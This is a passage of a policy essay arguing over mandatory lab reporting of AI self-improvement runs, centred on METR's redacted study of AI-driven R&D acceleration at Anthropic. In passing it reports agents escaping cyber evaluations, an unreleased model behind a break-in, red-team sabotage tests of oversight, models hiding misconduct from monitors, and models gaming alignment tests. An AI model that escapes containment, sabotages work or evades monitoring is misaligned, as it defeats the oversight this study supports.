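For all other runs, a lab could publish quarterly totals for the runs it made for each goal and purpose, the time agents worked without supervision, and the cases of unexpected conduct it found. It could add the figures that Sarma and colleagues found missing, including how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI. Labs would need shared definitions to make their totals comparable. Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Another lab could count the same computing as safety work and appear more cautious without doing anything differently.

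An outside reviewer could check the totals against a random sample of runs. The formula given earlier for repeated attempts on RepliBench also gives the chance that a sample includes at least one mislabelled run. If 1% of runs are mislabelled, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one, but the chance falls to 0.3% if only one run in 100,000 is mislabelled. Sampling can therefore reveal careless record-keeping but will rarely find an isolated escape. Labs need automatic searches of all their records to find one.

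The reviewer would then need to know how well the search works. Chan and colleagues describe a method called oversight red-teaming, in which researchers instruct an AI to sabotage work in a controlled setting and measure how often the lab's systems catch it. If a search finds 80% of these planted cases and 40 real ones, there are probably about 50 real cases in total. This estimate assumes that real cases are as easy to find as planted ones, so it would be too low if the model hid its conduct well.

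## The argument for compulsory reporting and the objections to it

No current law clearly requires a lab to report a self-improvement or money-making run, so anyone who wants such reports has to argue for a new legal duty. The argument has four premises:

1. Some of these runs can cause serious harm before the lab releases the model.
2. People outside the lab can't reliably find out about the runs otherwise.
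3. A report would let someone reduce the risk.
4. The benefit would exceed the cost.

If any premise is false, the argument fails. A reporting duty could require individual reports only for runs that reach the real world or affect a later model, and quarterly totals for the rest.

### Whether a run can do serious harm before release

METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before the public can use them, and that testing them shortly before release is therefore inadequate for managing their risks. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a clear example, because it happened during an evaluation and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

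Self-improvement adds a danger because it could speed up AI development. METR warns that if AI systems greatly accelerated this work, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* explains that when a model does much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and then does even more of the work. Each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

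A sceptic can answer that most of these tasks are simulated and bounded. An agent in Vending-Bench spends only simulated money, and its simulated year ends on a fixed day. An isolated test of training speed produces a number and some code that staff may throw away. Little real harm has been recorded, either. Project Vend's worst losses came from discounts and underpriced metal cubes, and none of the break-ins that labs disclosed in 2026 clearly began with a self-improvement or money-making task.

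But labs also believed that the cyber evaluations were closed, and the agents got out. Training on a simulated business can also have effects outside the simulation, because the model keeps what it has learned. A reporting rule could exempt closed simulations that don't change a model, which would remove most of the harmless runs the sceptic has in mind. For money-making tasks, the premise is therefore plausible for real trading and for training, but weak for ordinary profit tests.

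Reports on individual runs suit people who worry about accidents, but they would not reveal the danger from faster AI development, which no single run causes. Anthropic's faster progress came from tens of thousands of agents doing ordinary research, and a report on any one of them would look harmless. People who worry about acceleration should instead ask for totals, such as how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments.

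### Whether outsiders would find out anyway

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". He compares the public to a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and to whom both look extremely fast. By the same reasoning, a large acceleration inside a lab might be hard to notice from its products.

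Labs already publish a lot, however. Anthropic publishes its R&D Automation Index, OpenAI has a framework for reporting misalignment, and both report self-improvement tests in their system cards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study appeared. People with inside knowledge had also been saying loudly that AI would soon speed up its own development, so METR's result did not surprise him. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its models' pre-training loss, the prediction error described earlier. METR found that this error had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

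Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why voluntary publication may not be enough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

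The number matters because Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was below that threshold, and only readers of the private version knew it might already have crossed it. The public statement was still defensible because Anthropic's best estimate was below two. A lab can therefore give readers the wrong impression without publishing anything false.

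A legal duty to report would not have prevented this by itself. If a law only required a lab to say whether it had crossed its threshold, Anthropic could have answered with the same sentence. The law would have to require the estimate and its range of uncertainty.

Anthropic later gave a clearer answer in a document that companies must file before selling shares to the public. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The public would probably have learned this anyway, because Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had already promised a report on the same question. Still, the filing shows that compulsory disclosure can produce a plain statement about self-improvement.

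### What METR saw at Anthropic and what readers saw

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available test of how much an outsider can learn about a lab and report. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

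METR had broad access, which included forecasts for future models as well as the internal test scores and training figures mentioned earlier. Its team still disagreed about what this evidence meant.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the terms of publication. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted, to state whether a finding depended significantly on it, and to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

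METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz notes that it cut the analysis of what might slow progress down, and 80,000 Hours reports that it cut most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

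Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing it.

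METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In the debate that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord argued, according to 80,000 Hours, that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the test scores would show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Neither Ord nor any other reader can examine the evidence that METR found more persuasive.

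Cotra (2026) described this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before the study appeared. In her view, readers may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can also tell a thorough evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. METR acknowledged that its study did not meet this standard of openness.

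### Evaluators who work inside a lab

Anthropic has since given METR more lasting access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic therefore lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from the acceleration study.

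Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are the only evaluators so far in the highest of three tiers. The table compares the tiers with the acceleration study and with an earlier METR project at four labs, described in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

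| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the lab can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Any non-public evidence, but it has no editorial control |
| METR's acceleration study | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it was removed |
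| Highest tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction |
| Middle tier | More than the lowest tier | Redactions that evaluators can publicly dispute |
| Lowest tier | What a narrow investigation needs | The whole report, because publication needs approval |

The highest tier is a clear improvement on the acceleration study, in which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. The size of the improvement depends on how Anthropic interprets the narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. If Anthropic also counts training methods as architecture, later reports could omit much of the evidence that was missing from the November report.

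Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison omits the fact that banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that experts therefore worry about the evaluators' independence. The article, which carries Reuters' text, adds that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

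Embedded evaluators weaken the case for compulsory reports only while a lab lets them stay. They can read the logs and question staff, so they can see things that a report would leave out. A law could require every large lab to admit an evaluator and give someone other than the lab the final say on redactions.

### Whether anyone could act on a report

Outsiders have already found faults that labs could repair. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, this time with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These testers had hands-on access, so their success is better evidence for inspections than for written reports, though inspectors could still use reports to decide where to look.

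Other labs could use the information too. Cotra points out that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they learn from each other mainly through what they publish. She often talks to lab researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical help with monitoring or alignment training, but these documents seldom give enough detail to copy a method. Scientists outside the companies could also contribute more if they had the evidence, and they gain much less from faster progress than lab employees.

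One objection is that a regulator might understand a report but be unable to act on it. METR's study had no legal force and did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. A regulator has more power if the lab has already promised to act at a particular point. Anthropic plans to have specific measures in place by the time it reaches its threshold of two years' progress in one year, including stronger protection against theft and monitoring of all activity in its AI development. After announcing that it had crossed the threshold, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. The American state laws require large labs to follow their published safety policies, so if these measures are part of Anthropic's policy, a report that it has crossed the threshold could give an attorney general grounds to enforce them.

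A shortage of skill is harder to fix. Cotra argues that even experts have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. She considers the companies' current safety claims too vague to prove or disprove, and worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature. If she is right, a regulator would have little to check a lab's conclusions against. It would do better to collect facts, such as what an agent did and what access it had, and let several groups of researchers interpret them.

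Reports may also become formulaic. A lab that has to answer the same questions every quarter will learn which answers cause no trouble, and its lawyers will reuse them. Weak evidence can also meet a reporting requirement. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, but it would have satisfied a law that required "a staff survey".

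Regulators could reduce this problem by changing some questions each year and comparing a few reports with the underlying logs. Changing the questions makes reports harder to compare over time, so a good form would keep a few fixed questions, such as the longest period without human input, and vary the rest. Without occasional checks, reports would probably become a formality. METR could criticise the February survey because METR had more than the published text. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the material it received.

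### What reporting would cost

**Trade secrets.** A report could reveal a lab's methods, which may be worth billions of dollars. Separate versions for the public, a regulator and an outside reviewer, as in the specimen report for Run B, would protect most of these methods. But a person familiar with the evaluators' negotiations told Reuters that the problem can't always be avoided, because assessing the risk may require information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

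Recipients of confidential reports can also lose secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator holding reports from every large lab would be a more attractive target than METR, so it should hold only what it needs and leave the most sensitive material on the lab's premises. Illinois already allows labs to handle audits this way.

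**A guide to faster progress.** McCandlish's concern about a roadmap is more serious than a concern about ordinary business secrets, because it involves everyone's safety. If a few ways of using AI agents explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, publishing them could let other developers accelerate too. But the concern applies less to results than to methods. Anthropic let METR publish that progress had roughly doubled. Rivals can learn from this that acceleration is possible, but not how to achieve it. OpenAI's data on pre-training loss also show results rather than methods. The argument is strongest against publishing methods and much weaker against showing them to a regulator or a resident evaluator.

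Reporting even a bare result might encourage rivals to speed up. A lab that learns its competitor is improving twice as fast as before has a reason to hurry, and so does a government that fears falling behind another country. The same knowledge could also help labs slow down together, because a company can't be confident that others are keeping to an agreed pace unless it can see how fast they are going. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the answer may depend on whether labs have an agreement before the figures come out.

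**Spoiled tests.** If a lab publishes the exact tasks it uses to test a model, later models may train on them or recognise them. Cotra notes that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether training has taught models to game tests of alignment. A lab could avoid this by giving the full task to a reviewer and publishing only a description until it retires the test. METR made a similar compromise when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It explained its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code.

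**Burden.** METR's acceleration study took about 28 person-weeks, by the staffing figures above. Four such studies a year would occupy roughly two people for each lab, plus the lab's own staff time for interviews and redactions. A company the size of Anthropic can easily afford this, but qualified evaluators are in limited supply. A small developer would find the work much harder. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to its own advantage, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws partly answers that concern.

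### When the benefit exceeds the cost

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that a lab's runs lead to a serious harm, *u* the chance that nobody outside would learn of the danger in time without a report, *r* the chance that a report would then lead someone to prevent the harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Reporting is worthwhile if these multiply to more than its yearly cost, *C*:

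$$p \times u \times r \times L > C$$

Suppose *p* is 1%, *u* is 50% and *r* is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. For a loss of $1 billion, California's threshold for catastrophic property damage, reporting is worth $500,000 a year. For a loss of $100 billion, it is worth $50 million a year. If reporting costs $5 million a year, that is more than it is worth in the first case and far less than it is worth in the second. Two people could therefore agree about how often things go wrong and how useful reports are, yet disagree about the law because they imagine disasters of different sizes.

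The inequality treats cost as a sum of money, but McCandlish objects that publication could raise *p* itself. With the same numbers, reports would prevent one serious harm in twenty (50% × 10% = 5%). If publishing them made such harms more than about 5% more likely, they would do more damage than good, however large *L* was. This is a good reason to keep methods out of public reports, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a confidential reviewer, unless the reviewer is likely to leak them.

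The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for confidential reports on a few runs, combined with public totals, than for full publication.

### Where researchers, labs and the government stand

Sarma and colleagues at RAND write that AI is already helping to build better AI and that "the window for oversight is shrinking". The figures they want from labs are all totals, so they are more concerned with the pace of progress than with any single run. Because they don't know how fast AI will improve, they favour policies that would work reasonably well across a range of outcomes.

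Ball also starts from uncertainty about whether automated research will only speed up familiar progress or change the nature of AI itself. He acknowledges the sceptics' point that each further gain in reliability tends to need far more computing power, but he also cites Amodei's estimate that a lab directed by people already makes its use of computing about four times as efficient each year. In the second part of his essay, he argues that automated research justifies targeted policy action either way. He also asks policymakers to keep "the hysterics to a minimum" and to deal with the subject in the dull language of ordinary policy.

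OpenAI called for compulsory rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. National safety rules could require reports on internal runs or only tests before release, so OpenAI's general support for regulation doesn't show whether it supports requiring those reports. The company's attempt to control what outside reviewers publish is compatible with its call for regulation, because a lab can accept that a regulator should see information without wanting competitors to read it.

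Anthropic gives selected evaluators deep access and lets them publish, with limits on what they can reveal. Of the positions described here, this approach offers outsiders the most detailed view of a lab, but it depends entirely on the company's consent.

ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and the voluntary White House accord fits this approach. Sacks's attack on Anthropic shows one reason to distrust calls for regulation from within the industry. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Sacks was wrong about the company's motives and that the real disagreement was about the technology. By his account, Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, whereas Anthropic's Jack Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself. The exchange came before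 the break-ins of 2026 and before METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Sacks and Clark disagreed mainly about a fact, namely whether AI would start to accelerate its own development. METR's findings favour Clark on this point, though they concern one company and tasks with clear measures of success. Other factual questions remain open:

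- How much a rival could speed up by reading the evidence that Anthropic removed.
- Whether regulators would act on warnings, and whether their action would come in time.
- Whether publishing the pace of progress makes labs hurry or helps them slow down together.

Evidence could narrow all of these disagreements. For example, New York and Illinois will soon receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and their experience could show whether officials do anything with them.

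People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how much a small chance of an enormous disaster should count against the benefits of faster research, and about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who favours self-policing wants evidence of harm before the state imposes a duty, while someone who favours compulsory reporting may think a lab should have to show that its secret work is safe. Some people also believe the public has a right to know about work that could affect everyone, even if no regulator could use the information, so they don't need the third premise.

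METR and McCandlish disagree little about the facts, and both accept that the redactions make the study harder to check. They differ on how much public scrutiny is worth giving up to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic made that decision for this study, although it had a commercial interest in the outcome. An independent official with access to the full report could have weighed the same two concerns without that interest.
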